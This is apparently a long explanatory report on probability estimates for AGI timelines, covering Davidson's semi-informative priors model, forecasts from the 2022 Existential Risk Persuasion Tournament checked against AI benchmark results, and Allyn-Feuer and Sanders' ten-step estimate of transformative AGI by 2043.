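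Davidson used the same reference class to set a lower bound of 1/3,000. At that value, a serious research field would have only about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a hundred years, and he thought a lower value would be overconfident.

His next reference class guards against setting the probability too high. In 2020 scientists were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high chance of arriving in any given year, several would arrive every decade, and that does not happen. Davidson expected fewer than one every 20 years and inferred that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If the expected rate is only one every 40 years, the probability should be below 1/300.

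He also considered how often any invention has transformed work and society as thoroughly as AGI might. He assumed this had happened twice in history, and that the chance in a given year rises with the amount of technological progress that year. This gave a ceiling of 1/130, because AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative invention of any kind.

The data Davidson trusted most came from mathematics. AI Impacts had recorded how long well-known conjectures stayed open, and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. But Davidson thought this number was the weakest guide to AGI, because proving a theorem is not much like building a machine that can do everything.

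| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
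| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

Davidson weighed these by judgment rather than with a formula. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more either way. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular explainer from Epoch AI, mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is his probability of AGI by 2036, assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300.

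### The seven years from 2026 to 2032

By the end of 2025, 69 years of research had failed to produce AGI. For the seven years from 2026 through 2032, the formula becomes 7/(N + 75). To show how much the failures matter, the table also gives the chance of AGI that the same forecaster would have assigned to the first seven years of research, before seeing any failures.

| First-trial probability | Years to even odds, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the first seven years | Chance in 2026–2032 |
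|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.70% | 0.65% |
| 1/3,000 | 2,999 | 0.23% | 0.23% |

Sixty-nine years without AGI more than halve the yearly chance for someone who started at 1/50. They hardly change it for someone who started at 1/1,000, because that person already expected AGI to take about a thousand years. Davidson reached the same conclusion about AGI by 2036. In his model, a probability well below 5% comes mainly from an initial view that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, and very little from the lack of AGI since 1956.

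Even Laplace's rule gives only about 9% for these seven years. The long record of failure is therefore a decent argument against a 50% chance of AGI by 2032, at least for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but it is a poor argument for a chance as low as 0.1%.

### Working back from 0.1%

Under this formula, the chance of AGI in 2026–2032 is below 1% only if N + 75 exceeds 700, so N must be above 625. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 meets that condition and is inside Davidson's preferred range. A forecaster can therefore use this model to reach "under 1%" without making an assumption Davidson would call extreme.

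For the chance to be under 0.1%, N + 75 must exceed 7,000, so the first-trial probability must be below about 1 in 7,000. In 1956 the forecaster would have had to expect that a well-staffed research field, working every year without a break, would need nearly 7,000 years to have an even chance of building AGI. She would have given the field about a 1.4% chance of succeeding in its first hundred years. Even the lowest first-trial probability Davidson thought defensible, 1/3,000, gives a chance of more than 0.2%.

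Some other routes to 0.1% leave the first-trial probability at 1/300. Each one requires a strong belief of a different kind.

One is to start counting earlier. Someone might say that the attempt to automate work began with civilisation, around 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a failed trial, the chance for 2026–2032 drops to just under 0.1%. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year with thousands of AI researchers and fast computers. Davidson reweighted the early years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. The chance for 2026–2032 is then between 1.2% and 1.4%, not far below the 1.9% from a 1956 start.

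A forecaster could also reach a lower number by believing that AGI is probably impossible. Davidson allowed for this by splitting the starting probability between "impossible" and the ordinary model, then raising the probability of "impossible" with each year that passed without AGI. To get from 1.9% to 0.1% this way, a forecaster would have had to be about 93% sure in 1956 that nobody could ever build AGI. Davidson put that probability at 10% or 20%. Most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and the human brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence, though it doesn't show whether anything non-biological could.

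A forecaster could also use far fewer virtual successes. With about a hundredth of one, her estimate for a single year falls from 1/300 in 1956 to about 1/7,200 after 69 years without AGI, and the seven-year chance is again just under 0.1%. This would make sense if she had been sure at the start that AGI was either very easy or extraordinarily hard, because a few decades of failure would then rule out "very easy". Davidson rejected even a tenth of a virtual success, because nothing known in 1956 justified assuming that those were the only two possibilities.

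A forecaster can reach a much lower probability by dividing AGI into parts. Suppose they believe that three separate problems remain unsolved, that researchers have worked on each since 1956, and that progress on one tells us nothing about the others. Even with Laplace's generous starting probability of one half, each problem has only about a 9% chance of being solved in 2026–2032. Multiplying the three chances together gives about a 0.08% chance that all three are solved. Davidson did a similar calculation for AGI by 2036 and got a chance under 1% with three such problems and 0.03% with five.

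He called the assumption of independence aggressive. In his example, even if researchers had solved 997 of a thousand problems since 1956, the forecaster would still treat the last three as unrelated to that success. But a method that solves one problem in AI often helps with another. The forecaster must also know that exactly these problems remain and that AGI needs every one of them. That is knowledge about the state of AI research, so the low probability no longer comes from the base rate.

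### Counting researchers and computation

Calendar years are a crude measure of research effort, because only a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands do now. Davidson therefore tried two other kinds of trial, and both usually raised the estimated probability of AGI.

For the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have ever spent on AI. He used percentages because research tends to have diminishing returns. Another thousand researcher-years matter much more when the total is two thousand than when it is a million. Percentages also suit a forecaster who doesn't know whether AGI needs ten times as much work as people have done so far or ten thousand times.

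Davidson assumed that his starting probability of 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at a typical rate, which he took to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in American research between 1930 and 2014. His preferred estimate for AI research was 11% a year, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. Growth of 4.3% equals about 4.2 successive increases of 1%, and growth of 11% equals about 10.5, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half typical years.

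Multiplying both the past and future years by two and a half raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 8%, and the chance for 2026–2032 from 1.9% to 3.6%. The extra past effort adds more failures, but these lower the estimate only slightly when the first-trial probability is low, and the extra future effort raises it almost in proportion. To get the chance for 2026–2032 under 0.1% with these adjusted years, a forecaster would need a first-trial probability of about 1 in 17,000 for each typical year.

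The 11% growth rate is uncertain because estimates in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21%. At 3%, AI would be growing more slowly than a typical field, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to 3.2%, below the calendar-year figure.

When trials are measured by computation, each one is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to train a single AI system. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and companies had begun spending much more on it. Davidson's largest example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for around $4.6 million.

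Davidson used OpenAI's work on image recognition to estimate how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Over seven years, better methods had cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. He estimated that total research had roughly doubled in that time, so in his main case he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, this gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

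His central figure for computation was higher, at 15%, because he also used speculative comparisons with biology. One of them supposes that nobody could have built AGI before using as much computation as a human brain performs in about two weeks. If so, almost all the years since 1956 were too early to count as failures, so the estimated chance stays high.

| Kind of trial | Low chance by 2036 | Central chance by 2036 | High chance by 2036 |
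|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The low column hardly changes. Someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and expects slow growth gets at most 2%, no matter how they count the trials.

### Eight percent, or less

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave a starting weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight towards the options that made the lack of AGI by 2020 least surprising. This gave a chance of AGI of about 8% by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100.

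His low estimate for 2036 was 1%. For this he used a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gave no weight to computation, and gave 20% to AGI being impossible. For his high estimate of 18%, he used 1/100, faster growth and mostly a start date of 2000, around when a large project could first afford a computer as powerful as the brain. He considered both estimates quite extreme because each combines several choices that push it in the same direction.

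These figures assume only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated estimates assuming it had not arrived by the end of 2025, and his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, so the 8% figure is now out of date. Much of that fall comes from the period shrinking from sixteen years to eleven. If the 4.6% is spread fairly evenly over 2026 to 2036, the seven years to the end of 2032 account for about 3%.

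A 3% chance supports the weak claim that AGI by 2032 is unlikely, and fits "extremely unlikely" as climate scientists use the phrase. It is also 30 times 0.1%.

### Is a "trial" anything real?

AI research since 1956 has not been a series of yearly attempts at AGI, each with the same chance of working. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined, has no sensible probability, and has no bearing on whether later trials succeed. The commenter called the resulting estimate useless.

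Davidson's model answers part of this objection, because the length of a trial makes no difference if the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. Someone who expected even odds after 299 years can count in months instead. She then has 3,588 months to even odds, 828 months of failure and 84 months ahead, which gives 84/(3,588 + 828 + 84), the same 1.9% as before. Under Laplace's rule, the result depends on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years of research is 91% if a trial is a year, and 99% if a trial is a month. In Davidson's model, the forecaster can ignore trials and just say how long she would have expected AGI to take.

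The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too much had to come first. Davidson therefore tried versions in which AGI needs multiple separate achievements, so that the chance of building it is tiny at first and rises for decades. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25%. With two achievements, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rose to 6.9%. It rose because these versions put less probability on the 1950s and 1960s and more on later years.

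Unlike the forecaster's argument from three unsolved problems, these versions of the model don't assume any particular number of missing achievements, so only one might be left. The crude assumption of a constant chance therefore probably doesn't raise the model's answer much too high, and it may make it too low.

### Who picks the reference classes?

The choice of reference classes affects the result much more. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. Those would give much lower first-trial probabilities. They also suggested using the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not calculate the probabilities these would give.

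Davidson replied to the worry that his method would also make the philosopher's stone look likely. No large and growing research field is trying to find the stone, people searched for centuries without finding it, and experts don't think it can exist. Each of these facts changes an input and lowers the result. The reply works because AGI differs from the stone in all three ways, but it wouldn't settle an argument with someone who thinks AI researchers are mistaken about what is feasible.

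Hindsight can also distort the choice of first-trial probability. It should be what someone would have thought in 1956, but anyone choosing it now knows that the next seven decades produced no AGI. If they pick a lower number because of that and then also update on the failures, they count the failures twice. The people who met at Dartmouth were much more optimistic than a probability of 1/300 a year implies.

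Davidson also conceded that his method is too coarse to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. If he had dropped the condition that AGI must cost no more than a human, the same reference classes would have applied, and he would probably have picked much the same numbers. His 8% is therefore not specific to his exact definition.

### Evidence the model leaves out

The person in isolation has never seen an AI system and doesn't know what today's programs can do, how fast they are improving or what researchers think is missing. Davidson left this evidence out so that a forecaster could first settle on a starting probability and then adjust it. He said that for some people it is the most important evidence.

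In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made his figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so it is no longer obvious whether the omission makes the figures too high or too low. He noted that surveys of AI experts and a colleague's draft study of how much computation AGI might need gave higher probabilities than his model. The evidence from economic history was mixed, since steady American growth counted against a sudden change, while some long-run models of world output pointed towards one.

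No one appears to have published a revised version of the model in 2025 or 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, hosts the report, Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, with an editor's note that some content may be outdated. The years are easy to update, as the formula shows, but the forecasts of research and spending would take more work. Those forecasts matter most when a forecaster counts researchers or computation.

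Someone who accepts the calendar-year model with a first-trial probability of 1/300 starts at 1.9% for 2026–2032. To get down to 0.1%, she needs evidence about 19 times more probable if AGI isn't coming by 2032 than if it is. To get up to 10%, she needs evidence about six times more probable if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't. In either case, the evidence has to come from what AI systems can and can't do, and from how quickly that is changing. If she has looked at none of this and still says 0.1%, she is assuming that AGI was always going to take thousands of years.

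## Low probabilities put to the test: AI questions in a 2022 forecasting tournament

Unlike Davidson's imaginary forecaster, the 169 people in a 2022 forecasting tournament had seen AI systems when they predicted how soon AI would pass certain tests. Some of the dates they were asked about have now gone by. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier tournaments, gave one AI result a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and it happened. They also gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance. Very few low-probability forecasts about AI can be checked yet, so the superforecasters' errors on the nearer questions are worth examining closely.

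### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Some of the experts worked on AI, others on nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general. All participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

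Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online, each among themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate, after which the members forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the whole process.

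Rewarding accuracy is hard when the answer may be decades away, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. For years after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer they came. They also gave prizes for well-argued rationales. Reciprocal scoring rewards skill at predicting other forecasters, which may not reflect skill at predicting the future. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better on reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group.

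*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had a financial incentive to do so.

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement.

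### Four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned well-known tests of AI. One was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The others were about the best scores on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from school to professional level; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

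| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | gold-level performance in July 2025 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | well above expectations |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | well above expectations |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | well above expectations |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The percentages are the probabilities each group gave to what happened. Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts' forecasts may look worse than they were, since events with a one-in-four chance often happen. Only the Olympiad forecasts were under 10% in both groups.

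### Outside AI

The superforecasters' disadvantage disappears over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups did much better than educated members of the public, and that the median tournament participant beat the public sample by 1.82 standard deviations.

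Climate technology helps to explain how the superforecasters caught up. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both groups expected too much progress. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts on all six of these questions, which made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

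An even more cautious forecaster would have done well overall. Individual participants did not beat an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can foresee fast change.

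The institute also couldn't use accuracy on the 38 questions to decide whose long-range views to trust, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero.

### Reading a 2.3% event that happened

If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in 43 of the events she gives a 2.3% chance will happen. The Olympiad result could be one of them, but that depends on what else might explain it.

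Suppose superforecasters' probabilities for AI events are ten times too low, so that events they put at 2.3% happen 23% of the time. The gold medal was then ten times as probable as it would be if they were calibrated, a Bayes factor of 10. Someone who gave this error a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 53%, and someone who gave it 1% should now give it about 9%. Those are large shifts from one event, but neither settles whether the superforecasters are miscalibrated.

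Each event given a 2.3% chance that doesn't happen is weak evidence that the forecaster is calibrated. The probability of it not happening is 97.7% if she is calibrated and 77% if her forecasts are ten times too low, so each one multiplies the odds that they are too low by about 0.79 (the Bayes factor). It takes roughly ten such events to offset the evidence from one gold medal.

People discuss the Olympiad forecast because the outcome was surprising, and that selection affects how much it should count as evidence. If all 38 questions had been about independent events with a 2.3% chance, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. It would be unfair to pick out that one afterwards and count it as a Bayes factor of 10 against her. This defence is weaker for the superforecasters, because their other three AI forecasts erred in the same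 direction, a pattern that can be found without searching all 38 questions.

### Four results, fewer than four tests

Multiplying the probabilities of the four AI results gives the chance of all four only if the results are independent. If they were, that chance would be 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 1 in 32,000, on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. The results would then favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a Bayes factor of 65.

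Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the results are independent, and they aren't. The same language model can take MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, so a better model tends to score higher on all three. Better language models also made the Olympiad result possible. A forecaster who underestimated how fast these models would improve therefore made a single mistake that affected all four forecasts.

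At the opposite extreme, suppose an Olympiad gold by 2025 could happen only if the other three results did too. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The Bayes factor in favour of the experts falls from 65 to 3.7. The right number is between the two, and probably well below 65.

### An earlier surprise on MATH

Some forecasters had already been badly wrong about MATH. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, launched a contest for forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, at the end of June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%.

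| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising deliberately distorted images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing them. They had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in 2025, but AI nearly reached that level three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

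The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the result would have counted towards 2023, for which the forecasters had predicted 21%.

The miss might be partly due to low prizes, which averaged about $20 per person per question, and to Hypermind's website, which sometimes prevented people from entering a wide enough range. A separate forecast provides a partial check. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, using software without those limits. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

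Steinhardt's second review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), scored MATH and MMLU forecasts from a wider group that included Metaculus, the XPT participants and himself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated, and that the Hypermind forecasters were the furthest off. Better forecasts were therefore possible, at least for people who had just seen everyone else's prove wrong.

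Steinhardt's contest is a second test, with different forecasters and an earlier date, but it isn't wholly separate evidence because it shares two benchmarks with the XPT. It also makes the XPT forecasts harder to excuse, because the XPT stayed open for four months after the surprising MATH result.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Progress on distorted images was slower than the Hypermind forecasters expected, and an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found no evidence of bias in either direction when it pooled all the questions from an AI tournament on Metaculus. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its writer's mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, which already seemed clearly too low by early March. Adding ten points to every AI forecast would be a poor remedy. These results suggest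 instead that AI forecasts need wide ranges, and a probability of 1% or 2% leaves very little room for one.

### What the same people said about AGI

The tournament's AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar gives the median answers.

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
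| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The 9% is the median answer of five AI experts, too few to represent the field. The outcome also depends partly on Bostrom's own judgment. He might still deny that AGI exists after most people have accepted that it does, or he might accept a system that others would reject.

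The superforecasters' 1% covers about eight years, or roughly an eighth of a percent a year. For the probability to reach 20.5% by 2050, the yearly chance after 2030 has to average about 1.1%, nearly nine times as much. The two forecasts are coherent if the superforecasters had a reason to expect the yearly chance to rise only after 2030.

The superforecasters chose their 1% for AGI deliberately. They were willing to use much smaller numbers, and in the same tournament they gave a probability of 0.0001% to AI causing human extinction by 2030. Their AGI forecast was ten times 0.1%, and they made it in 2022, nearly three years before the Olympiad result.

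Another question defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and gave it a 5% chance by 2035. The median expert expected it in 2046 and gave it a 5% chance by 2029.

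These numbers were not very stable. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a median chance of 13%, less than they had given Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Some of the gap is due to the survey's different definition of AGI, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. But about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, though the dates are nearly the same.

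Other forecasters with good records gave probabilities far above 1%. In January 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI by 2030 a 31% chance, though it defined AGI as a system that could pass a very demanding Turing test. Part of that thirtyfold difference comes from the definition, and the rest is disagreement between people who had all earned some trust on other subjects. One XPT team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

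### A gold medal is not AGI

Someone who gave AGI a very low probability can reply that none of these tests is AGI. One XPT team made this point in 2022, accepting that "domain-specific AI" had often progressed faster than experts predicted but saying that this was not the same as AGI. History gives the team some support, since Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else. An Olympiad problem is short, has a clear answer and needs no knowledge of a particular workplace, while AGI would have to do nearly all intellectual work, including jobs that take months and have no known answer to check against.

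How much protection this gives depends on why the forecaster was pessimistic. Several XPT teams argued that deep learning was reaching its limits, and one wrote that current AI research was "a dead end for AGI". If a forecaster also expected slow progress in mathematics for that reason, the gold medal weakens the premise behind both forecasts. But it is little evidence against her argument if she was pessimistic because AI couldn't learn on the job or handle physical equipment.

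The superforecasters' own figures allow a rough check. A forecaster who in 2022 gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance can work out her new probability of AGI after the gold medal. She estimates how likely the medal would have been in a world that did get AGI by 2030, multiplies that by 1%, and divides by 2.3%.

| Chance of gold by 2025, if AGI comes by 2030 | AGI by 2030, after the gold medal |
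|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 22% |

To stay at 1%, she has to think that gold by 2025 was no more likely in worlds with AGI by 2030 than in other worlds. That is hard to believe, because if AI will do nearly all intellectual work by 2030, it should probably be good at school-level competition mathematics a few years earlier.

She can avoid the 22% by saying that the 2.3% was a mistake and that she should have given the gold medal 20% from the start. With the same 50% as before, her probability of AGI then rises only to 2.5%. But this means admitting that one of her AI forecasts was almost ten times too low, and she would need to explain why the 1% she gave at the same time isn't also too low. Other evidence since 2022 matters too, including any signs of progress toward AGI that she would have expected by now and hasn't seen.

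A forecaster who first says 0.1% after July 2025 already knows about the gold medal, so she shouldn't update on it again. But these tests should still give her some doubt about low AI forecasts in general, including her own. If there is a 9% chance that her forecast is ten times too low, her 0.1% becomes about 0.18%. If the chance is 53%, it becomes about 0.6%. Both figures are below 1%, so the tournament alone gives a forecaster who says "under 1%" no strong reason to change her forecast.

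## Multiplying ten steps: the 2023 argument for less than 1% by 2043

Ted Sanders won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament. In 2023, he and Allyn-Feuer published *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which lists ten things that would all have to happen for AGI to transform the economy by 2043. They estimated the chance of each and multiplied the ten numbers together to get 0.4%.

Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They entered an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Anyone who finds 0.4% too low can replace whichever of the ten numbers they dispute and see how much the result changes.

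### A high bar

The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to be $25 an hour; about 90% of the world's workers earn less than that. That amount has to cover computation, a share of the cost of training, and a robot body if the job needs one. They also required the systems to be in use throughout the economy by 2043.

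This definition excludes an AI as intelligent as a person, even one that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers, if it needed too much computation to be affordable. It also excludes robots that could do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid workers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI over the same twenty years, and called AGI that met their definition "transformative" to distinguish it from lesser kinds.

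The forecast depends on the date as much as on the definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought", because ten more years would leave time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks. Going from 0.4% by 2043 to 3% by 2053 implies an average yearly chance about thirteen times higher in the extra decade than in the first twenty years. Sanders thought twenty years was probably too short for progress to speed up sharply, but he was much more open-minded about forty.

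### The ten steps

Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AGI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice, with feedback after each attempt |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a human brain on 2023 chips would cost far too much |
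| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots are much worse than human bodies, but improving |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Easy if AGI needs 100,000 silicon wafers, nearly impossible if it needs a billion |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments will react to fears about jobs and national security |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An advanced but expensive AI might advise people to slow down |
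| War does not derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Better biotechnology makes engineered pandemics more likely |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | About a 10% chance of one in twenty years, and half of those would delay AGI past 2043 |

The first five numbers multiply to 1.06%, and the last five to 38%. Together they give 0.40%.

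The last five steps allow for wars, pandemics and depressions, as long as they don't delay AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that most wouldn't.

For the algorithms, they looked at four problems that should be much easier than AGI: walking, driving, reading medical scans, and simulating a worm with 302 nerve cells. By 2023 none of these had gone as well as people had hoped, despite years of work and, for driving, about $100 billion. They inferred that something fundamental was still missing, and considered 60% an optimistic estimate for this step.

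The learning step concerns how quickly an AGI could master a job. An AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, needs as long as a human chef does, because faster chips don't shorten the baking time. A thousand copies could bake at once and share what they learned, but they would all make their first soufflé with the same bad recipe. People need twenty or thirty years of this kind of learning to master a complex job. If AGI had to learn the same way, one based on an algorithm invented in 2035 would still be learning in 2043.

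### From a million dollars an hour to twenty-five

The step concerning the cost of running AGI has the lowest probability of the ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated it by comparing how much computation AGI might need with how cheap computation might become. Earlier estimates had put the human brain's work at about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second, roughly what a single advanced AI chip can do. They thought this was too low by a factor of about 100,000. A factor of 1,000 came from research showing that it takes an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one real nerve cell. The remaining factor of 100 came from counting every moment when a cell might fire, not just those when it does.

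That gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. In 2023 a leading chip, Nvidia's H100, did about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. They assumed that renting one in bulk cost $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To get below $25, the cost had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

They expected chips to supply only a small part of this. Computation per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, or about 38-fold over fifteen years. They estimated a 98% chance of at least a tenfold improvement and a 48% chance of at least a hundredfold improvement. Electricity was a further obstacle, because physical limits on transistors make it harder to save energy than to cut manufacturing costs.

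The rest had to come from AGI needing less computation than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they didn't know how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from 10¹⁶ operations per second or fewer up to 10²⁵ or more. They then combined each of these with every possibility for the chips. For example, if AGI needs 10¹⁷ operations per second and chips become 100 times better value, an hour costs $2.50. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16%.

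The 16% is rough because the possibilities are a factor of ten apart and four of the combinations come to exactly $25. It counts those four as failures. Counting them as successes would raise it to about 25%, and the final answer from 0.4% to 0.6%.

Critics mostly attacked the estimate of the brain's computation. One pointed out online that driving uses many of the brain's strengths, such as seeing, predicting and planning. If driving takes 1% of a brain, then on this estimate a driverless car should need at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. Driverless cars already on the road used about 10¹⁴, so they should have been hopeless whatever their software. Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted changing his mind. He thought driverless cars still coped badly with snow, crowded car parks and new cities, and that handling these might need far more computation.

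He also calculated that lowering the estimate for the brain by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step. That would raise the final probability to between 0.6% and 0.9%, still below 1%.

### What it takes to reach ten percent

The same holds for most single changes. The answer would be 2.5% if AGI were certain to be cheap enough, and 1.06% if nothing could derail progress. Even a reader who raises one of the numbers to 100% will get an answer far below the judges' 10%.

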